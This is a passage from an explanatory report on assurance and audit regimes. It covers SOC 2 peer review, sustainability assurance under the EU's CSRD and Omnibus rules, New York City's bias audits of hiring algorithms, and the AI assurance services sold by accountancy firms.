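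Files that fall materially short of professional standards count as "nonconforming", which makes a poor rating more likely. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or have an outsider review its completed work. From 1 June 2026, AICPA staff also planned to contact review leaders early in the process when the firm under review had a SOC 2 practice. Under a programme the AICPA has run since the mid-2010s, a specialist checks the reviewer's conclusions in some cases.

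This guidance addresses the right problem. Comparing five files side by side would probably have exposed reports like those in the Delve leak, if the final versions resembled the drafts. But a firm that starts producing thousands of reports a year can do so for a long time before its next review, and it chooses and pays the other accountancy firm that reviews it. Peer review also misses firms that have not enrolled. Pawlicki noted that CPAs who sign fraudulent reports without being enrolled, and people who sign without a licence, are breaking state law. State accountancy boards are responsible for catching them, but rely largely on complaints.

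### The next version of the criteria

Even a careful auditor can test only against existing criteria. The Trust Services Criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA last revised their points of focus in 2022, before most companies had begun using generative AI. A SOC 2 report on an AI company will cover matters such as who can access its servers and customer data, but it need not cover whether the model gives harmful or false answers.

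Accounts differ on whether the AICPA's planned changes will cover AI, apparently because it has two separate projects under way. One is a rewrite of its attestation standards. Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* reported that the AICPA published the draft in February 2026 and opened it for comment until 30 June. The rewrite will affect how auditors do SOC 2 work but does not alter the criteria. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, a compliance vendor's guide, also warns readers not to confuse a section of the attestation standards with the Trust Services Criteria.

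The revision of the criteria themselves is expected to deal with AI. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, an announcement for a training session, calls the changes "forthcoming" but gives no date. KPMG expects shorter criteria written specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, with new or expanded material on AI. The announcement also lists bias, explainability and model reliability among the risks that auditors should already consider when a service uses AI, but it doesn't make clear how many of these will become criteria. In the meantime, a buyer who wants more coverage of AI can look for a SOC 2 examination combined with an audit against AIUC-1, a private, insurance-linked standard for AI agents.

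## Sustainability reports: voluntary assurance before mandatory rules

In the late 1990s, few laws required sustainability reports, and no gatekeeper asked for assurance on them. A multinational that published an unaudited one therefore risked much less than a start-up without a SOC 2 report, which can lose a sale. Some companies still bought assurance. Sustainability reports cover subjects such as greenhouse gas emissions, workplace accidents and conditions at suppliers, and readers had reason to suspect that companies picked the flattering facts.

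Perego and Kolk (2012), in *Multinationals' accountability on sustainability*, followed 212 of the world's largest companies and collected their reports for 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2008. The number of companies publishing a report rose from 84 to 147, and the share of reports with an assurance statement from 21% to 56%. Twelve companies, eleven European and one Australian, had assurance in all four years, and most of them were in oil and gas or utilities. Another 118 never had it. British companies bought assurance for 37 of their 50 reports, and American companies for 12 of 108. Perego and Kolk attribute the low American figure to fear of lawsuits, which is plausible, but their descriptive data cannot confirm it.

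In 2009, Roger Simnett, Ann Vanstraelen and Wai Fong Chua published a larger study, covering 2,113 companies from 31 countries that had produced sustainability reports between 2002 and 2004. They modelled first whether a company bought assurance and then whom it hired. Companies with a greater need to build credibility and reputation were more likely to buy assurance, and for that purpose it did not matter whether the provider was an audit firm. Companies were more likely to choose an auditor in "stakeholder-oriented" countries, where firms customarily answer to employees and communities as well as shareholders. These results concern the companies' motives and do not show that readers trusted the assured reports more.

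### Rules for reporting and rules for checking

Reporting standards specify what a company should disclose and how to measure it, so they supply the criteria. Assurance standards cover how the practitioner should plan the work, gather evidence and word the conclusion. Different bodies wrote the main standards over about 25 years.

| Standard | Writer | First issued | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRI guidelines | Global Reporting Initiative | 1999 | Reporting on a company's social and environmental performance |
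| IFRS S1 and S2 | International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) | 2023 | Reporting on sustainability matters that affect investors |
| European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) | European Commission | 2023 | Reporting on a company's effects on the world and the world's effects on the company |
| AA1000AS | AccountAbility, a London institute | 2003 | Assurance centred on the people a company affects |
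| ISAE 3000 | IAASB | 2003 | Assurance on almost any subject |
| ISAE 3410 | IAASB | 2012 | Assurance on greenhouse gas statements |
| ISSA 5000 | IAASB | 2024 | Assurance on sustainability information generally |

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) brought businesses and campaign groups together to write its guidelines. It advised companies on outside assurance but did not require it. AccountAbility made its assurance standard, AA1000AS, free to use. The IAASB began work on its greenhouse gas standard in December 2007, when governments were considering stricter emissions rules. Simnett, Nugent and Huggins (2009), in *Developing an international assurance standard on greenhouse gas statements*, argued that a new standard was an appropriate response by the profession. ISSA 5000 is broader than the greenhouse gas standard. *Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability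 Assurance* (2026) calls it "framework-neutral", meaning that practitioners can use it whichever reporting standard the company has followed. They can also use it for either limited or reasonable assurance.

In the early years, many providers followed no recognised standard. Perego and Kolk found that 31% of assurance statements referred to GRI, AA1000AS or ISAE 3000 in 2005, and 51% did in 2008. Providers often combined these standards, and Perego and Kolk describe the result as "pick and mix". An investor comparing two statements could not assume that the providers had done similar work.

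### What accountants and consultancies tested

Suppose a mining company reports its carbon emissions accurately but leaves out a river its mine has polluted. An accountant working under ISAE 3000 agrees with the company in advance which information to examine. If they choose only the emissions figure, the accountant can correctly give a clean conclusion without looking into the river. Under AA1000AS, the provider asks whether the company identified and responded to the issues that matter to the people it affects, so villagers downstream could bring the river into the engagement. But the 2008 edition of AA1000AS also let a company choose an engagement limited to these questions, which could leave the emissions figure unchecked.

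Channuntapipat, Samsonova-Taddei and Turley (2020), in *Variation in sustainability assurance practice*, interviewed 19 practitioners in Britain in 2014 and early 2015. Fifteen worked for accountancy firms and four for other providers, such as environmental and engineering consultancies. The accountants marketed their rigour and the global reach of their networks. One Big Four director called ISAE 3000 "more robust" than AA1000AS and considered it an advantage that small rivals could not really use it. The IAASB's 2013 revision had opened ISAE 3000 to competent practitioners from outside the profession, but the consultancies were still reluctant to commit to it and preferred to pick a standard that suited the client.

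The consultancies marketed their knowledge of the subject. A manager at one said that people with an engineering background were better placed to check a client's data. A manager at another complained that when a Big Four firm had to visit factories in 20 or 30 countries, it often sent its local financial auditors, who might not know about such things as the conversion factors used to calculate emissions.

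Both sides were describing their competitors' weaknesses, and four interviews are not many to judge the consultancies by. But the complaints could both be true. An accountant can trace every fuel bill to the company's records and still miss that the company multiplied the total by the wrong factor, while an engineer who spots the wrong factor may have no systematic way of choosing which fuel bills to check.

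### How the assurance statements compared

Perego and Kolk also scored 180 assurance statements on a 19-item checklist with a maximum of 27 points. The items included whether the statement named the provider, explained who was responsible for what, and reached a conclusion.

| Provider | Share of statements in 2008 | Average score, all years |
|---|---|---|
| Accountancy firms | 45% | 13.7 |
| Certification bodies | about 11% | 13.5 |
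| Specialist consultancies | 13% | 10.8 |
| Others, such as academics and campaign groups | 31% | 5.9 |

Accountancy firms and certification bodies did best on the formal items. Accountants were cautious in their conclusions and said little about whether the company had left out important subjects or responded to the people it affected. Specialists and certification bodies gave fuller recommendations. No accountancy firm scored above 22, but at least one certification body reached 27. The low scores in the last row came largely from Japan, where many companies hired academics or other individuals who rarely cited a standard.

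The average score rose from 9.7 in 1999 to 12.9 in 2008, still less than half the maximum, with almost no improvement after 2005. The checklist drew on recommendations from GRI, AccountAbility and the European accountants' federation, so it measured how closely a statement followed their advice. A provider could gain points by writing a fuller statement without doing any more testing.

The scores also don't indicate whether assured reports were more accurate than others. Testing this would require an independent measure of what the companies reported, such as emissions readings from a regulator. Counting later corrections would be easier, but the results would be ambiguous because a careful provider may find old errors and make a company's record look worse. Without an independent comparison, the growth of assurance suggests that companies wanted it but is only weak evidence that it improved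 their reports.

### How practitioners made the subject auditable

Accounting researcher Brendan O'Dwyer followed practitioners in two Big Four firms as they tried to build the new service. *The case of sustainability assurance* (2011) describes their considerable discomfort. The assurance standards gave vague guidance, so practitioners often relied on highly subjective judgements about evidence. Their firms' financial audit training and internal controls also hindered new methods.

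Both firms eventually acknowledged publicly that financial audit methods were not enough. They proposed that auditors check whether the data were reliable, while outside experts representing the company's stakeholders judged whether the report was complete. Many practitioners doubted that these outsiders had the expertise. The proposal would also have given them the task accountants found hardest, which in the mining example is noticing that the report omits the river.

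Financial auditors treat an error as material if it could change a reader's decision, and they commonly start from a numerical threshold. Materiality is much harder to judge in a sustainability report's paragraph on relations with local villages, and most sustainability data also lack the cross-checks of double-entry bookkeeping. Canning, O'Dwyer and Georgakopoulos, in *Processes of auditability in sustainability assurance*, interviewed practitioners in one Big Four firm about this problem. Those without an audit background decided what was material by intuition, then used the firm's structured audit methods to justify the decision. Teams of accountants and other specialists then worked towards a shared view.

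This reliance on judgement is hard to reconcile with the IAASB's requirement that suitable criteria lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results. Two teams with different intuitions could both document their work well and still reach different conclusions. However, financial auditors also depend on judgement, and a structured method at least makes a team write down its reasons so that a reviewer can challenge them.

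*Seeking legitimacy for new assurance forms* (O'Dwyer, Owen and Unerman, 2011) gives a more favourable account of the same period. It found that practitioners tried to win acceptance by talking to the likely readers of their statements, writing longer statements and encouraging readers to influence what they examined. Critics of auditing had feared that new forms of assurance would close down this kind of discussion.

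### Who won the market

The most recent worldwide figures come from a survey by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and its American and British partners, which covered about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions and is summarised in IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026). Among companies that disclosed sustainability information for 2024, 75% had assurance on at least some of it, compared with 51% in 2019. Limited assurance made up 83% of the engagements worldwide and 99% in the United States, according to *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (Morrison, 2026). The survey counts a company as having assurance even if its provider examined only one or two figures, so the 75% does not show how much of a typical report anyone has checked.

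Audit firms issued 57% of sustainability assurance reports for 2021 (IFAC, 2023), 58% for 2022 and 55% for 2023 (AICPA & CIMA, 2025), and 59% for 2024. They have therefore held a small majority of the market since 2021, but not in every country. In 2021, other providers held the majority in Britain, Hong Kong, India, Japan, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. In the United States, audit firms' share was still only 32% in 2024, up from 28% in 2023.

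Where companies publish the information partly explains this. Companies that include it in their annual report overwhelmingly hire their financial auditor to assure it. Worldwide, 76% of companies reported sustainability information in annual or integrated reports in 2024, but in the United States a separate sustainability report was still the most common form. American assurance reports also came out an average of 124 days after the financial audit report, by which time many investors would already have acted on the accounts.

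Susan Coffey, who heads public accounting at the AICPA and its British partner, called the growing use of audit firms "a good sign for capital markets and investors". The AICPA represents accountants, so this view is to be expected. Morrison also notes that the latest rise partly reflects a fall in the number of separate reports that other providers issued per company, which would raise the audit firms' share even if they won no new clients.

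### The European Union makes limited assurance compulsory

New legal requirements in Turkey and India account for much of the growth in assurance in 2024. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its earlier law required an auditor to check only that a large company had provided a non-financial statement, although member states could demand that someone verify the contents.

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which the European Union adopted in 2022, required limited assurance from the start. The practitioner had to assess the report's compliance with the European reporting standards, the company's process for deciding what to include, the report's digital tagging, and the company's disclosures on which of its activities counted as environmentally sustainable under EU law.

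The European Commission would later assess whether reasonable assurance was feasible and then adopt standards for it by 1 October 2028, after which companies would have to obtain it. According to the directive's preamble, the requirement was delayed because practitioners had no agreed view of what reasonable assurance would involve, especially for forecasts and descriptive statements, and because the deeper work would cost more. Companies could choose reasonable assurance before then.

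The Commission reopened these rules in February 2025 as part of an "Omnibus" package to reduce the burden on business. A first directive that year postponed some of the CSRD's start dates (A&O Shearman, *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ*). *Directive (EU) 2026/470* then changed the substance of the rules. It entered into force on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to put most of it into national law (European Parliament, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*). The earlier size limits in the table come from Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*.

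| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Listed companies, apart from the very smallest, and any company meeting two of three tests: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover, 250 employees | Companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees |
| Limited assurance | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Deadline for the EU's limited assurance standard | 1 October 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
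| Reasonable assurance | Standards by 1 October 2028 if feasible, then compulsory | No standards and no planned move |

The EU dropped reasonable assurance to avoid raising companies' costs, so it no longer needed the feasibility study that was supposed to decide the question. The Commission's May 2026 draft of the revised reporting standards also cut the mandatory data points by more than 60%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026). The revised standards apply to financial years from 1 January 2027, according to EFRAG's *European Commission Publishes Delegated Act on Revised ESRS*.

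Some of the pressure for these cuts came from companies' experience of assurance. The first group reported in 2025 on their 2024 data, before the EU had an assurance standard, so practitioners had to work from national rules or general ones. Companies complained about how assurance providers did the work, and the 2026 directive acknowledges that the lack of a common standard contributed to the companies' problems. It also warns that providers may "inadvertently encourage" companies to report unnecessary information or to spend too much on deciding what is material. Without a clear standard for how much evidence is enough, a cautious practitioner has a reason to ask for more paperwork. That paperwork can go unused, like the design documents that software vendors once wrote for Orange Book evaluators.

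### What the rules kept from the voluntary market

The EU replaced the voluntary reporting criteria but kept much of the assurance practice. Companies under the CSRD must follow the European standards instead of choosing among frameworks. Worldwide references to GRI fell in 2024, largely because the European standards had come into use, but those standards retain GRI's focus on a company's effects on society. Limited assurance, which most companies were already buying, became the legal requirement and is now likely to remain so.

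Auditors also kept their leading position. The CSRD gives the assurance work to the company's financial auditor by default. Each member state may also allow other audit firms and accredited independent providers to do it, but the independent providers must meet requirements equivalent to those for auditors on training, independence and quality control. A specialist consultancy can therefore be excluded in one country and compete in another. The 2026 directive eased the requirements for audit firms, which now need to designate only one suitably qualified partner for sustainability work. In 2022 the EU recognised that its rules might concentrate the audit market further, and asked the Commission to report on this by the end of 2028.

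The directive does not give AA1000AS a comparable place, but it includes part of the standard's approach. The practitioner must examine how a company decided what to report, so a polluted river is harder to leave out of the engagement than it was when the company and its accountant could agree to look only at emissions. The auditor also may not help prepare the report it will check, which matters because the same firms had often provided both consultancy and assurance.

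In the United States, the accountancy profession is writing the new assurance rules itself. The AICPA (2026) expects to adopt its proposed rewrite of the attestation standards in 2027. In *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*, Bramwell (2026) reports that the draft adds one section on examinations of sustainability information and another on reviews. The new rules would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, with earlier use allowed.

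The proposal would govern how accountants assure sustainability reports, but it would not require any company to buy assurance. It also would not bind the engineering firms and other providers that issued about two-thirds of American assurance reports in 2024.

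## Hiring algorithms: New York City's bias audits

Audits of hiring software were voluntary for a much shorter time than assurance of sustainability reports, which companies had been buying for two decades before the European Union required it. Many employers use algorithms to score or rank job applicants, and by 2021 a few vendors had commissioned outside audits to answer concerns that their tools discriminated. That year New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to have some of these tools audited for bias every year. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

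### The audits that vendors commissioned

HireVue sells software that records job candidates' interviews by webcam and scores them with algorithms. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician and author Cathy O'Neil, to audit the software. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the tool could fail. The audit revealed that the system was setting aside very short answers, such as "I don't know", for human review, and that minority candidates gave more of them. HireVue began scoring these answers like the rest.

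ORCAA stated that its work was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" and that it had taken HireVue's word on whether the promised fixes were in place. HireVue's press release (2021) quoted the more flattering finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) reports that critics accused the company of using a narrow audit for publicity. HireVue made the full report available, and ORCAA had encouraged it to choose a difficult case, but readers who saw only the quoted finding could not tell how little the audit covered.

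The other well-known audit was of pymetrics, a start-up that has job applicants play twelve short games and uses a model to compare their play with that of the employer's best staff. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how computer scientists at Northeastern University examined the company's source code and data. They tested whether pymetrics followed the "four-fifths rule", a US federal rule of thumb that a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The auditors also tried, without success, to get a biased model past the system's checks by feeding it manipulated data. They concluded that pymetrics did what it claimed.

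Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, in full, before it saw the findings. The contract and budget were public. However, the two sides had agreed that the auditors would not question the use of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. The auditors also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered outside their expertise. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper says they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

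The Northeastern team had better evidence than ORCAA but asked a narrower question. Neither audit tested whether the candidates a tool favoured did the job better.

### Which tools and auditors the law covers

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and employment agencies, because the city has little power over software vendors based elsewhere. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Under its definition, a tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things:

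- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- lets the output overrule conclusions from other evidence, including human decisions

Two employers can use the same software and have different legal duties, because an employer that says its recruiters treat the score as a minor factor needs no audit. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Campaign groups wanted to delete the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

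The auditor must be independent. The rules reproduced in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) exclude anyone who helped to develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. Auditors need no licence or accreditation, and the company under audit can choose and pay them.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The summary gives the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city does not collect the audits in one place.

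### How a bias audit became a ratio

The rules turned "bias audit" into a short calculation. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Suppose a tool screens 190 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
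| Men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 90 | 27 | 30% | 0.75 |

The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The women's ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths, but the law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the figure could lead to a lawsuit. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in this example. If the tool had selected two more women, the ratio would have been 0.81.

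The ratio does not measure whether the tool identifies good employees, and a program that picked applicants at random would tend to score close to 1.00. The calculation also leaves out disability and age. This omission affected HireVue, which hired DCI Consulting Group in 2023 to audit its algorithms against the city's proposed rules. According to HireVue (2023), the audit would examine race, gender and their combinations. ORCAA had also considered candidates with disabilities and those who were less comfortable with technology.

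Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If three of the 190 applicants were Native Hawaiian, the audit could omit them. The statistical reason is that a rate based on three people means little, but the audit then provides no information about the smallest groups.

The ratio may also poorly reflect how a particular employer uses the tool. The rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers. And a scoring tool could place equal shares of men and women above the median while giving nearly all the top scores to men. An employer that interviewed only the top tenth would then interview very few women, despite a published ratio of 1.00.

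### Few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents in October and November 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 among them that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

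The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that their tool was exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city, which may be what some of the law's supporters wanted. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so rates could differ for other kinds of work.

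Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But when Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts, some said that many or even most hiring tools fell below that threshold, and several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This suggests that employers were more willing to publish good results, though the evidence is testimony from a small group, and auditors would gain business from a stricter law.

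The interviews also showed how much freedom auditors had. One said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split. The law made the employer responsible for the audit, but vendors often held the data and were reluctant to release it.

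### What the published audits contained

For a later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, far more than the earlier study had to examine. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because an audit contains many ratios, but it shows that employers published at least some unfavourable numbers.

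The larger problem was the quality of the data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. These gaps can change the impact ratio. If the earlier example had 20 more applicants whose sex was unrecorded, all of them women, and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 27 out of 110 and the impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.61. If the tool selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1.07.

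Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing people are unlikely to have all belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure was 28%.

The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats real people. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

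### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

DCWP relied on complaints to find violations. But an applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website has the same difficulty the Cornell students had, and usually cannot know how much weight the employer gives a score. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised DCWP's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that across 32 companies, DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential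 ones. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of them went wrong, according to an employment guide by N'dure.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCWP agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The city has since passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees, but it does not appear to have changed what an audit must test. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still listed the 2021 law and the original rule.

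### Thin criteria or weak enforcement

Thin criteria explain why the published audits reveal so little better than weak enforcement does. An employer could follow every rule and still publish a table that left out disability, job performance and its own cut-off score, so stricter enforcement would have produced more of these tables. The rules also left auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). At least one audit firm responded by deriving more detailed criteria of its own, which Lam and colleagues set out in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024).

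Employers' discretion over whether the law applied to them explains the small number of audits better than the thin criteria do, since a short calculation with no pass mark should be fairly easy to buy and publish. The 23 employers that declared themselves exempt are direct evidence of this discretion, although some were probably right. The Comptroller's review also suggests that enforcement was weak, because its staff found many more potential violations than DCWP did at the same companies under the same law.

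The two problems also made each other worse. The audit produces a number that a lawyer could use in a discrimination case, and the law gives employers no protection for publishing it. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines could reach $547,500 a year, while a federal lawsuit could cost much more. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 may therefore decide it is safer not to publish it, particularly if the city rarely checks. Adding a pass mark without better enforcement could give employers even more reason not to publish.

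Since January 2026, Illinois law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Unlike New York City's law, it does not require a bias audit or the publication of audit results.

Researchers have proposed changes to New York's law. Wright and colleagues would extend it to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and the agency to publish all audits in one place. Outsiders could then compare audits, as they can with website certificates, and much more easily identify employers using a covered tool without a registered audit.

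## AI assurance sold by accountancy firms and consultancies

New York City's law specified which numbers auditors of hiring tools had to calculate. Companies also use AI to answer customers' questions or read medical scans, and for most of these uses no law specifies what an audit should test. Accountancy firms and consultancies are offering audits anyway. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*, a Financial Times article (Kissin, 2025), reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services by mid-2025, and compared the opportunity to the income the firms had gained from sustainability assurance. PwC (2025) announced its service, Assurance for AI, the next day.

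### What the firms sell

Suppose an online shop uses a chatbot to answer questions about refunds. A large firm could sell the shop five kinds of work:

| Service | What the firm would do | What the shop would get |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggest who should approve changes to the chatbot | Recommendations |
| Readiness work | Compare the shop's procedures with a law or standard | A private list of gaps |
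| Controls testing | Check whether staff reviewed conversations every week, as the shop's rules require | Findings on how the shop manages the chatbot |
| Model testing | Put several hundred questions to the chatbot and count the wrong answers | Error rates |
| Signed opinion | Examine the chatbot or its controls against stated criteria, under an assurance standard | A report that outsiders can rely on |

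PwC describes its offer as "independent assurance and other related services" but does not specify which of these services are assurance. Of the six benefits it lists for clients, three concern the client's governance, its own monitoring, and how its procedures compare with leading practice. The other three concern data, explanations of the AI's results, and the "integrity, robustness and fairness" of the system. None is a signed opinion for outside readers, although PwC says its teams have experience of attestation.

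Deloitte (2026) announced expanded services in August 2026 and was more open about the mixture, saying it combines "advisory and assurance services". Most of the announcement covers advice and readiness: AI strategy, governance frameworks, workshops, risk assessments, and redesigning a client's controls. Deloitte also offers to validate models. It mentions SOC reports and certifications only in a list of its areas of expertise.

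EY and KPMG describe their work in similar terms. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023) promotes accountability through "evidence, controls and human oversight". *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026), an EY article, presents independent assurance as one way to build trust, along with governance, controls and board oversight. KPMG sells its services under the name Trusted AI and has a certificate under AIUC-1, the insurance-linked standard for AI agents.

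The announcements don't break down revenue by type of work, so the only evidence of the mix is what the firms choose to advertise. On that evidence, most of the work is advice, readiness work and controls. Model testing is a smaller part, and signed opinions are the rarest.

### How far the firms are from an opinion on a model

In June 2025 Pragasen Morgan, EY's technology risk leader in Britain, told Kissin that the firms were "still quite a way away" from unequivocal assurance on an AI model. He said none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance. One reason was that an audit firm could face large claims if a product it had assured did not work. The other was that models change as they take in new data, so they do not always react in the same way.

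The second reason is easier to deal with. Many models do not learn from their users after release, though suppliers replace them with new versions. An auditor could name the version it tested, date the opinion and ask each question many times. Readers would have to accept that the opinion did not cover later versions, as they already do with Common Criteria certificates.

Liability is a harder problem because a customer might blame the auditor even if its opinion was accurate. For example, an auditor could accurately report that the shop's chatbot had answered 97% of test questions correctly, and a customer could still lose money on a wrong answer. PwC's British firm was already checking clients' chatbots for accuracy and bias, so the firms can do at least some of the testing, but they have been slower to sign public conclusions.

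### A German standard written by auditors

German auditors have had a standard for signed opinions on AI systems since 2023, when their professional institute, the IDW, issued IDW PS 861. The audits are voluntary and follow the general approach of ISAE 3000. The company describes its AI system, including the data, the model and the organisation around it. The auditor then judges the company's measures either on a given date or over a period, as in Type 1 and Type 2 SOC reports.

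The criteria have to cover four areas: ethical and legal requirements, whether people can follow how the system reaches its results, IT security, and performance. For a shop's chatbot, performance might mean the share of correct answers. But a standard for every kind of AI system can hardly set a single target, so the company has to supply much of the detail. Two shops could therefore both receive clean opinions even if one promised 80% accuracy and the other 99%.

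The AICPA and CPA Canada (whose predecessor helped create WebTrust) argue that accountants should have a central role in AI assurance because they already work under rules on independence, ethics and evidence, and can bring in specialists for technical questions. This is a good argument for letting accountants gather and document evidence, but a weaker one for letting them choose what to measure, which caused them the most difficulty in sustainability reports.

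### Many methods and few shared standards

Researchers have not settled on what to measure either. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits that looked beyond the AI model to the system around it. The shop's chatbot, for example, might work well alone but give wrong answers because it reads an outdated copy of the refund policy. The 58 documents that qualified contained more than 28 kinds of approach, from scorecards to simulations, and claimed to assess 33 different qualities.

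Technical performance was the most common quality, in 69% of the documents, followed by transparency in 57%. The documents covered seven qualities on average, and one listed 18. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Some measured less than they claimed. One audit of systems for detecting skin cancer reported only figures for the model, such as the share of cancers it caught, which do not measure how well doctors would perform using it.

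Nearly three-quarters of the audits were also internal rather than independent, often because outsiders could not get access to the data or the model. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work is closer to evaluation than to a formal audit.

The review's searches, in November 2024, covered mainly academic databases, and it excluded ISO standards, so it is not a survey of what accountancy firms do. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Researchers have good reasons to try different methods, but a firm that wants to sell an AI audit can find published support for a wide range of tests, including undemanding ones.

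### The British market

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has tried to count the sellers. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the country:

- 225 AI developers
- 182 diversified firms
- 84 specialised AI assurance companies
- 33 companies that had built up assurance for their own use of AI

PwC's claim seven months later to be "first-to-market" is therefore plausible only if it is limited to large professional services firms. One of its executives stated the claim with that limit in the same announcement.

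The 524 firms employed about 12,600 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, of which the specialists contributed £360 million. Gross value added excludes the cost of bought-in goods and services, so the firms' revenue would have been higher. Specialists and AI developers employed 96% of the workforce. The remaining 4%, or about 500 people, worked in the in-house group or for diversified firms, which presumably include the Big Four. If so, the accountants' influence in 2024 did not come from the size of their AI assurance workforce.

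The department also defines assurance much more broadly than accountants do, including training, consultancy, software tools and checks by the system's own developer. Much of the £1.01 billion would not be assurance under ISAE 3000. Kissin likewise found that some products sold as "assurance" were light-touch advice, or covered compliance with only one law.

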